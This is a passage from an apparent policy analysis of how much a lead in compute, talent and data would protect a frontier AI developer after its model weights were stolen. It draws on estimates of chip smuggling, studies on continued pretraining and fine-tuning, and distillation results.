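Epoch AI does not discuss the theft of weights, but its test also applies to it. Theft is the most lopsided efficiency gain possible, since the thief gets a whole model without using any training compute and the leader gets nothing. But the advantage is limited to that model, and the developer with more compute is better placed to build the next one.

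### Smuggled, rented and imported chips

A thief can't copy chips, but it can obtain more of them despite export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought China chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because no one knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

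Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they rent about a million H100-equivalents, again with a wide range. US law restricts the sale of advanced chips but not their remote use. A bill to restrict remote use passed the House of Representatives 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

These rented chips seem usable for large training runs, although ChinaTalk thinks the delay in communicating with them from China probably makes them useless for that. During training, chips mostly exchange data with others in the same data centre, so the delay between the data centre and the company's offices matters little. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their main models in South-East Asia on chips they could not legally import.

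Some chips reach China through mistakes or changes of policy. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC unknowingly made about three million chip components for Huawei, which had ordered them through another company. The components gave China computing power equal to about a million H100s. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the US government announced in December 2025 that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had cleared for export. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* that the shipments had stalled.

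All these routes are much slower than copying a set of weights. Smugglers needed about two years to bring in 3% of the world's compute, roughly as much as xAI had. The premise about chips therefore holds for the months after a theft, when the leader would start to recover. Over several years, it depends on whether the United States keeps its controls and how well it enforces them.

### How large the advantage is

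Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 15%, largely because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leaves out smuggled and rented chips, while ChinaTalk includes both. The most recent figures, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, come from customs records and data on Chinese production.

| Estimate | United States | China | What it counts |
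|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, for 2024 | 75% | 15% | Advanced chips suitable for AI |
| RAND, 2025 | 77% | 12% | Total compute capacity |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | not given | just over 5% | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones |
| ChinaTalk | not given | about 14% | Chips in China from all sources, and chips rented abroad |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Chips that have ended up in each country since 2022 |

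A chip's location also doesn't show who uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes of its own national shares. Those shares come from a data set covering only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Even so, each of these figures either gives the United States at least five times as much compute as China or would if most of the remainder were American. The AI Futures Project's estimate for 2024 has held up reasonably well and, if anything, overstated China's share.

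Production of new chips is far more lopsided than the existing stock. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 880,000 H100-equivalents during the year, less than 4% of the 23 million it expected from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that shipments of Google's own chips, called TPUs, reached two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the whole year.

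American companies also spend more on compute than Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project cited reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and estimated that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for them. That year, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Anthropic's spending has since reached nearly $10 billion a quarter and is growing fourfold a year. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they can't match that growth without state money.

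The advantage looks likely to last until about 2030. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that the best Western chip was three times as fast as the best Chinese one, down from about ten times in 2018. A year later, Epoch AI put the gap between Huawei's newest chip and Nvidia's at nearly sevenfold and expected it to grow to more than 17-fold in 2027. The two comparisons use different types of arithmetic, which may explain part of the apparent switch from a narrowing gap to a widening one.

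Huawei's main difficulty is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China produces, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre, but not until the late 2030s if enforcement is strict.

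If the thief is another American company, the leader's advantage in computing power is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. By the formula above, even the largest of these gaps, between OpenAI and Anthropic, amounts to less than two months. A leader therefore has little reason to expect that computing power would quickly restore its lead after a theft by a rival of that size.

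### Pooled chips and busy chips

A country's total compute matters to a race between developers only if its government can pool the chips. RAND compares compute to factory equipment. A country with fewer production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many units or try as many new designs. A state that stole a model and wanted only to keep up with the leader could concentrate its compute on a single model.

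At the end of 2025, such a state might have had enough chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total, including rented chips. If a national project had received two-thirds of them, the share the AI Futures Project assumes, it would have had 1.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI. Without the rented chips, which a foreign government could cut off, it would have had about 1.2 million, as many as Anthropic.

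OpenAI could not use all its chips for research either. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running models for customers. A government project with no customers could put almost all its compute into improving its copy of the model.

The balance has since shifted towards the American companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that OpenAI's computing power will grow about fourfold in 2026, to around seven million H100-equivalents. China's total would reach roughly 4.2 million if one adds all of Huawei's output and assumes smuggling stays at its 2025 level of about 480,000. That estimate may be too low because it leaves out any growth in rented chips or legal imports.

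| H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | End of 2026 (rough projection) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all uses | 1.7 million | 7 million |
| OpenAI, if half serves customers | 0.9 million | 3.5 million |
| Chinese national project with two-thirds of all chips | 1.9 million | 2.8 million |

Based on the 2026 figures, OpenAI would have 2.5 times the compute of a Chinese national project, enough for a lead of about four months. If half of OpenAI's chips were serving customers, the ratio would fall to 1.25 and the lead to about one month. OpenAI could reassign those chips in an emergency, but it would lose some of the income that pays for new ones.

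These figures probably overstate the computing power that the Chinese project could use. Blablová and Rahman report that dozens of developers share China's chips and that engineers find Huawei's software unstable and poorly documented. A government would have to take chips from companies that have customers to serve, and then make different types of chips work together. RAND estimates that China would need about 300,000 of Huawei's 2025 chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's, and that doing so would use more energy and require harder engineering. Counting in H100-equivalents adjusts for the chips' slower speed, but not for the software or the difficulty of connecting so many of them.

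The United States could also pool its chips. If it did so to the same extent as China, its project would have about seven times as much compute as China's, based on the latest national shares. That would be enough for a lead of about nine months.

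## Whether researchers and data give an edge that theft leaves intact

Chips alone may put the leader only a few months ahead of a rival that pools its own chips. The leader's researchers and data could extend that lead, because neither is stolen along with the weights. How much they add depends on what the leader's staff know that rivals don't, and on whether good research can make up for a shortage of chips.

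### What the leader's staff know

A file of weights contains the result of training but no record of how the developer produced it. The developer's staff know which data they used and in what proportions, what settings they chose for each stage, and what they did when a run became unstable. They have software that keeps 100,000 chips working on one model. They also know which ideas failed. A thief designing its next model may spend months of computing time repeating experiments the leader has already run.

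Experienced researchers also develop a sense of which results from small tests will hold up in a large training run. Scholars call this tacit knowledge, because people have it without having written it down. An intruder can copy code, experiment logs and internal documents, but not this judgement.

The thief needs some know-how even to run the stolen model. The weights file contains named blocks of numbers, while separate code specifies the calculations that connect them. In an online discussion, one participant guessed that getting an unreleased model to work without that code could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual its design was. Even Google's open-weight model Gemma took a fair amount of work to run properly, although outsiders had a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code. But the discussion also included the objection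 that someone who can steal the weights can very likely steal part of the code too.

The objection is convincing for the code that runs the model, since every machine that serves customers needs that code alongside the weights. Those machines don't need the training code or the records of past experiments, so a thief who broke into one could use the model almost immediately and still not know how to build the next one.

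Much of the leader's knowledge gets out in other ways. Rivals hire its researchers and read its published papers, and the AI Futures Project points out that they can also learn a lot by questioning its models. The project thinks such leaks are why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, moved to the Chinese company Tencent as chief AI scientist. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic built its own version of OpenAI's first reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If so, a skilled team may need to know little more than that something is possible.

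Political tension could slow these leaks. Li, an analyst quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), expects star researchers to keep crossing borders but students and mid-career engineers to move less, and says tacit knowledge will stop spreading as a result.

### What the know-how is worth

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much developers' own methods contribute to performance. They compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of ability. They then used a regression to split the differences in score into four parts: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, a fixed advantage for each developer, and a remainder for each model.

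Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80–90% of performance for the best models. Across all models, developers' own advantages explained 14–34% of the variation, depending on which models the analysis included. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

Those percentages could understate the value of know-how in a race between leader and thief. Compute dominates the results partly because it grew almost 5,000-fold between the best early model and the best late one. A leader and a thief training new models in the same year might differ in compute by only twofold or tenfold, and a moderate advantage in efficiency is important next to a gap of that size. If the leader has twice the thief's compute and its secret methods make each operation three times as productive, its effective advantage is sixfold. The formula used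 earlier for chips turns that into a lead of about eight months, compared with three months for the chips alone.

Efficiency differences this large exist. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. These figures probably exaggerate the value of secret methods at the frontier, because savings seem easier to find in small models. They also include the benefit of good data sets and of using larger models as teachers.

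Efficiency also varied among models from the same developer. After allowing for compute and release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of this variation is because developers tune models for different purposes. But if a company can't reliably repeat its own best results, its know-how is a less dependable advantage than the developer averages suggest.

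### Where the best researchers work

Epoch AI thinks the developers with the most compute probably also have the best researchers, because they can pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a study of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States, found that researchers moved to large, established companies as industry pay rose.

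Counts of published researchers favour China. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* traced the careers of more than 10,000 researchers whose papers were accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. It found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. Three years earlier the United States had led by 46% to 27%. The Economist got a similar result, 37% to 32%, from a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference.

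Neither count measures who has the best people at building frontier models. The Economist warns that Chinese scientists often need conference papers to win promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive companies. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* found that researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. Google was the top workplace in the 2022 ranking, but Peking University had replaced it by 2025. Google could have lost its place by publishing less, even if none of its researchers had left.

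Evidence on where people move is more favourable to the United States, at least for those already there. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and only ten had gone to Chinese ones. A few of those ten were very influential, including Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that 30 Chinese AI researchers were working in the United States in 2025 for each one who had moved the other way.

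However, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. It also says the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but ThePrint notes that Zeki, the firm behind such counts, tracks researchers outside China. In the first year or two after a theft, the leader would depend mostly on people it had already hired, so the decline in arrivals would matter more in a longer race.

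A Chinese thief would also have expertise. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart examined the 356 researchers behind DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of those whose careers they could trace, more than half had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Thirty-one researchers were named on all seven papers. Such a team has its own tacit knowledge, and would probably get more out of a stolen model than a government agency or criminal group that had never trained one.

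The theft doesn't take the leader's staff, but the reaction to it might drive some of them away. The AI Futures Project expects that many researchers would quit if their employer moved them to a secure military base and banned phones. Restrictions on Chinese-born staff would also hurt the leader, because about 35% of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions took their first degree in China, according to The Economist. Some universities are already more cautious. Purdue University, for example, withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China.

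### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The AI Futures Project doubts that even a large advantage in talent would save China. China has four times as many people as the United States and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering, but American companies recruit from all over the world, so the forecasters aren't sure which country has more talent. For the sake of argument, they assume China has two to four times as much.

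They write that China's advantage "barely even registers" compared with the 25-fold speed-up that their model gives for 1,000 times as many top researchers.

Their own figure, a 25-fold gain from 1,000 times as many researchers, suggests otherwise. If each doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same percentage, the speed of research is proportional to the size of the workforce raised to the power of ln 25 / ln 1000, or about 0.47. Doubling the workforce would then make research about 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it would make research about 1.9 times as fast. If the shortage of chips makes each doubling help less than the one before, the first doublings would speed up research even more than this.

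Better algorithms account for about 40% of progress in the trends that Gundlach and colleagues use. Two to four times as much talent would therefore make a thief's overall progress roughly 15–35% faster. A thief that would otherwise move at 0.8 times the leader's pace would move at 0.92 to 1.08 times that pace. A leader that needs to regain six months of lead would then take more than six years instead of two and a half if the thief moved at 0.92 times its pace, and would never regain it if the thief moved at 1.08 times its pace.

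But China's actual advantage looks much smaller. China has 1.2 researchers for each one in the United States, according to the Carnegie figures, which by the same calculation speeds up overall progress by about 3%. So although talent matters, it probably gives a Chinese thief little help at present because the two countries have similar amounts of it. The Economist calculates that the ratio could reach two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues.

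The calculation still depends on how well researchers can replace experiments. Good researchers save compute by choosing better ideas to test and designing smaller tests, but someone eventually has to try an idea at scale. Economists measure this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, which shows how strongly companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back progress.

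Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for AI research. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, then

ln(K / H) = constant + σ ln(w / r),

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. The estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. When wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee.

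They then changed one assumption, counting experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs instead of raw compute, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more experiments.

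The two versions disagree because they use different prices. One uses the price of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages while companies spent a growing share of their money on it. That pattern suggests they were substituting compute for staff. The other uses the price of a single near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to wages because frontier models grew so quickly. Companies paid the higher price instead of switching to more staff, as they would if they could not do without the experiments.

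The second result was more robust, staying close to zero or below it whenever Whitfill and Wu varied the data and methods. The first fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements, when they calculated compute prices differently.

The second version also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

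Suppose that chips and researchers have equal weight in the leader's research. The table shows how the thief's research effort, as a multiple of the leader's, depends on the answer. The middle column uses an elasticity of 1, the value that *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes.

| Thief's resources relative to the leader's | Elasticity 2.58 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
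| Half the chips, twice the researchers | 1.15 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Half the chips, four times the researchers | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| A tenth of the chips, twice the researchers | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| A tenth of the chips, four times the researchers | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

With an elasticity of 2.58, a thief with enough researchers could outdo the leader with a tenth as many chips. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Chinese developers with little compute spend heavily on experiments. An elasticity of exactly zero is also hard to believe, because it would mean that choosing experiments well makes no difference. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes researchers at Epoch AI who knew of no good estimate but expected some complementarity, since it is common elsewhere in the economy.

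Whitfill and Wu also treat all staff as equally skilled, so their estimates can't measure the value of unusually good judgement. Their second version does show that it would matter in predicting large runs from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, the same chips allow 1,000 times as many experiments. A leader whose staff are better at these predictions gets more out of every chip, and a thief can't learn that skill from the weights.

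### Data that comes with the model and data that doesn't

Even a thief that takes the leader's data sets along with its weights can't copy the customers, contracts and staff that supply the leader with more data.

| Source of data | What the copy already has | What the leader keeps gaining | What the thief could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interactions | Skills learned from past use | Records of new requests and of where its latest model fails | Users of its own products |
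| Paid experts | Skills learned from their past answers and corrections | New examples of work the model can't yet do | Its own experts, or answers from the stolen model |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Skills practised in them | Harder tasks for the next model | Stolen copies, or new ones written with the stolen model's help |

User interactions are the hardest of these for a thief to replace. Sheehan and Zhuang note that companies such as Google and Meta have far larger and more varied user bases than their Chinese competitors, and so know things about users that those competitors don't. A thief could put the stolen model into its own products, but Banerjee points out that the original developer might then recognise it. If the thief keeps the theft secret, it learns only from its own staff's use of the model. The chips that OpenAI uses to serve customers therefore still contribute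 something to research, because serving customers produces data that a secret project can't collect. Outsiders can't easily judge how much this data improves a frontier model.

Expert data depends more on money than on access. Developers pay programmers, doctors and other specialists to write model answers and correct the model's mistakes. A state that stole the model could hire its own specialists, and China has plenty of graduates. The stolen model can also produce practice material cheaply, but it is a poor source of examples for skills it lacks, so the thief has to pay for human work in those areas, as the leader does.

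A reinforcement-learning environment is a set of tasks with the tools to attempt them and a way of scoring the result. One example is broken software with tests that check whether the model has fixed it. Epoch AI argues that a rival that only trains on another model's outputs probably still has to build such environments, because reasoning well across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale trial and error. Someone who steals the weights gets a model that has already had that training. Environments are also software, so a thief who reaches the code may be able to copy them.

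The value of training environments doesn't last, though. A model that succeeds at a task on every attempt learns little from trying it again, so developers need harder tasks as their models improve. A thief who copied the leader's environments along with the weights would have many tasks that the stolen model could already do, and would need new ones at about the same time as the leader.

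## How far a thief can go by training the stolen model further

A thief can train the stolen model further, which gives people who expect a lasting loss another argument. The leader has already paid for the model's original training, so the thief can use all its own compute to improve the model. A rival without the stolen weights would first have to spend compute on reaching the same level.

The argument assumes that compute adds up across training runs. If K is the compute the leader put into the stolen model and T is the compute the thief adds, the thief's model should be as good as one trained with K + T from the start. Without the theft, the thief would have only T. But the leader can also build on the old model, and it has more chips. The theft therefore makes up for the thief's lack of K but doesn't put it ahead of the leader.

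### A worked example

In a simple example, the stolen model took one unit of compute to train. The leader trains its next model from scratch with ten units, while the thief trains its copy with one more. If compute from the thief's extra training adds perfectly to the original unit, the thief's model has had two units in total, so the leader's new model has had five times as much compute instead of ten times.

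If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as in the earlier formula for chips, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of 10.5 months and a fivefold advantage gives 7.3 months. Starting from the stolen model therefore saves the thief about three months. Under the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues use, the leader's new run cuts the reducible part of the model's loss by 30%, and the thief's extra unit of compute cuts it by 10%.

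| Compute the thief adds | Leader's advantage in total compute | Resulting lead | Lead if the thief started from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 5 times | 7.3 months | 10.5 months |
| 2 units | 3.3 times | 5.5 months | 7.3 months |
| 5 units | 1.7 times | 2.3 months | 3.2 months |
| 10 units | 0.9 times | none | none |

Building on the stolen model helps a thief with few chips the most, but such a thief also stays furthest behind the leader. A thief that could match the leader's ten units of compute would end up about two weeks ahead, unless the leader also built on the old model.

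These figures overstate how well the thief does because they ignore progress in algorithms. At the growth rates used earlier for training runs and algorithms, a run ten times as large would normally come about 17 months after the old one, and each operation would by then achieve as much as about 4.4 did in the old run. If the old run counts as one unit of training, the leader's new model has had 44 units and the thief's has had 5.4, only one of which came from the stolen model. The leader is then nine and a half months ahead, and starting from the stolen model has saved the thief one month instead of three. This still assumes that the thief knows the new algorithms and can apply them to an old model.

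But the leader doesn't have its new model during those 17 months. It competes with improved versions of the old model, and the thief starts from that same old model.

### Whether old and new training add up

The most direct way to improve the copy is to continue its pretraining on more text, as developers do with their own models. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. The resulting model has just over a trillion parameters, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), so very long further training is practical on large models. This doesn't show that further training is as good as spending the same compute on a new model, and the controlled experiments on that question are much smaller.

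Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, carried out more than 450 training runs on models of 15 million to one billion parameters. They pretrained base models on web text for different lengths of time and then continued training them on computer code or mathematics. The results fitted the formula

loss = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + E,

where D₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage, D₂ is the number in the second, and the other letters are positive constants. A larger D₁ gives the second stage a better starting point. But it also weakens the exponent on D₂, so each further token improves the model less.

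Liew and Kato also tried a formula in which only the total, D₁ + D₂, matters, which is the simplest form of the inherited-spending argument. The formula's error was more than 13 times as large. They would expect it to work if both stages used the same data. A thief that continued training on similar text might therefore get nearly full value from the leader's spending, while one teaching the model something new would get less.

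A model's size limits how much further training can improve it, so a thief might also want to enlarge it. Liew and Kato doubled the depth of models by stacking a second copy of the layers on top of the first. In one experiment they enlarged bases of half a billion parameters, some of which had eight times as much pretraining as others. Further training removed most of the benefit of the extra pretraining. The models built from the bases with more pretraining had a loss only 0.008 lower after 148 billion further tokens and 0.004 lower after 258 billion, with random variation of about 0.0015.

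On short training runs, enlarging an old model worked better than training a new one from scratch, but on long runs it worked worse. Liew and Kato extrapolate that the break-even point for doubling a 100-billion-parameter model is 13 trillion tokens. At that point, a model trained on 13 trillion tokens, doubled in size, and trained on 13 trillion more is no better than a new model of the larger size trained on 13 trillion, so the inherited training adds nothing. Their approximate formula gives a break-even point of about three trillion tokens for a trillion-parameter model. Moonshot's 15 trillion tokens exceed both figures, but the figures are extrapolated to models at least 100 times as large as any in the experiments.

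*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski et al., 2026) tests a way to start training a larger model from a smaller one's weights. The method suits a thief because it needs only those weights, not the developer's training records. It multiplies the old weights by 0.4, pads them with zeros to fit the larger model, and adds random noise so that the new parts can learn different things. In models of 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters, this worked most reliably when the new model was twice as large as the old one. The gains were clearest with no more than 20 tokens of training per parameter and faded with longer training. Beyond a certain increase in size, training from scratch worked at least as well.

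In the worked example, a common rule of thumb would have the leader spend its ten units on a model with about three times as many parameters and three times as much data. If the limits that Mallik and colleagues found hold for large models, a thief couldn't reliably enlarge the stolen model that much. It would do about as well to train a model of that size from scratch, which would take the compute for the whole run.

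Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, tried to estimate how much compute a model's earlier training is worth when the model is trained further on new data. They measured the model's loss on the new data and calculated how much compute a fresh model would need to reach the same loss using that data alone. They then added this to the compute they planned to use. For a model with eight billion parameters that had already been trained on six trillion tokens, they estimated the earlier training was worth 7 × 10^20 operations. That is less than half a percent of what the training would have taken by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

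That figure is hard to take literally, because most of the new data was ordinary web text. It was extrapolated from models with 100 million and 500 million parameters, and Zhou and colleagues used it only to choose training settings, for which it worked well. Even so, what the leader spent on a model can be a poor guide to how much of a head start it gives on a new task.

All of these experiments used models much smaller than frontier models. The pattern of diminishing returns is fairly likely to hold at frontier scale, because Liew and Kato found it across models that differed about 70-fold in size and with several methods of reuse. The break-even points are much less certain. Liew and Kato's formula implies that a base with less pretraining will eventually overtake one with more, but they didn't clearly observe this when they trained a small model on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

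### Post-training a finished model

A thief can also skip further pretraining and work on the later stages of training. These include fine-tuning, which trains the model on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks.

Fine-tuning can damage a model that has had a lot of pretraining. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers published copies from different points in its training. Before fine-tuning, a copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did better than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it did 2–3% worse on several tests, about the same as a copy with half as much pretraining. The researchers then pretrained much smaller models and added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each. The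 noise did more harm to models that had been pretrained for longer.

The researchers didn't see the problem in the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo, trained on up to three trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger one may not have been trained long enough for the damage to start. Meta trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter.

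Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the damage to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, sensitivity to changes in the weights stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply once the rate fell. Forgetting during fine-tuning increased at the same time. The timing suggests the falling learning rate caused both, although Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved it.

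If they are right, the leader has an advantage because it can go back to a copy of the model saved before the learning rate fell, when the model was easier to train further. Unless a thief also gets into the company's training systems, it has only the final version, which further training damages most easily.

The leader's other choices also affect how well a stolen model responds to further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares one-billion-parameter models pretrained with different amounts of weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing large. Models pretrained with more weight decay performed better after fine-tuning, and the amount that gave the best pretrained model didn't always give the best fine-tuned one.

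These obstacles look manageable for a skilled thief. Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning with a lower learning rate preserved more of a model's abilities. When Zhou and colleagues set the rate ten times too high for their eight-billion-parameter model, its average score was 47.6 instead of 51.3. Their published method for predicting good settings uses 70–90% less compute than trial and error. So a thief without the leader's notes might waste some training runs, but probably not many.

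Reinforcement learning may offer larger gains. Some researchers think it mainly makes a model more consistent at finding answers it could already find occasionally. If so, the stolen model's abilities would limit how far a thief could get. One test is to let the model attempt each problem several times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If reinforcement learning only improves consistency, it should raise the average score but not this one. Cursor, which makes programming tools, found that both scores rose when it trained Composer 2, its coding model based on Kimi K2.5. So, at least in programming, a thief may be able to train the stolen model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

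A better base model still leads to better results after post-training. In another experiment, Cursor gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of further pretraining on code, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. Versions with lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher reward after it. Three versions of one model are thin evidence, but if the pattern is general, a leader with a new and better base will get better results than the thief from the same post-training.

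The thief can also stop pretraining its own models and use those chips for experiments. Developers already use most of their compute for experiments, so this can't double the number a thief runs. A thief that used 20% of its compute for pretraining before the theft could run 25% more experiments, and one that used 40% could run 67% more. The thief can keep doing this only as long as the stolen base model is good enough to build on.

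### Synthetic data and distillation

More pretraining needs text the model hasn't seen, and the leader has probably already used much of the best public text. The thief could have the stolen model write more, but that text may be less useful. Developers who run short of fresh text can repeat it, paraphrase it or use another model's output. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measures how much fresh text a token from each of these sources is worth, and finds that the value declines with scale.

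If derived tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones in the worked example, the thief's added unit would count as half a unit, and the leader would be 8.6 months ahead instead of 7.3. But the leader's new run, with ten units, needs about three times as much text as the old one, so a shortage of text would reduce the value of that run too.

The thief might prefer a smaller model that runs on fewer chips, or one with a newer design. It can get either by distilling the stolen model. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into Qwen models of several sizes. Epoch AI collected the results on AIME and MATH, which consist of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions.

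| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, so their number roughly indicates how much computing power the model needs to run. With the same computing power, the seven-billion-parameter version can produce about five times as much text as R1. It scores less than five percentage points below R1 on MATH, but more than 20 points below it on the other two tests. A thief with few chips could accept lower scores in exchange for more text in routine work, though perhaps not in frontier research.

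How much training compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. In the R1 example, the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA, but at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Epoch AI thinks such narrow tests could be misleading, so it looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. OpenAI's smaller models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

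Epoch AI bases its guess of a severalfold saving on this evidence. Distillation also needs little data, since about four billion tokens were enough for the R1 experiments.

A saving of this kind helps a thief less than the headline figure suggests, because it applies to reaching the stolen model's level, which the thief has already done. If distillation produced a replacement for a third of a unit, a thief with one unit would have two-thirds left to train that cheaper or more modern model further. That could well be better than using the whole unit on the old model, but the thief still wouldn't have the leader's ten units.

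### What the weights allow that questions don't

A rival can also distil a model without stealing it, by paying for access and collecting its answers, but someone who has the weights can do much more.

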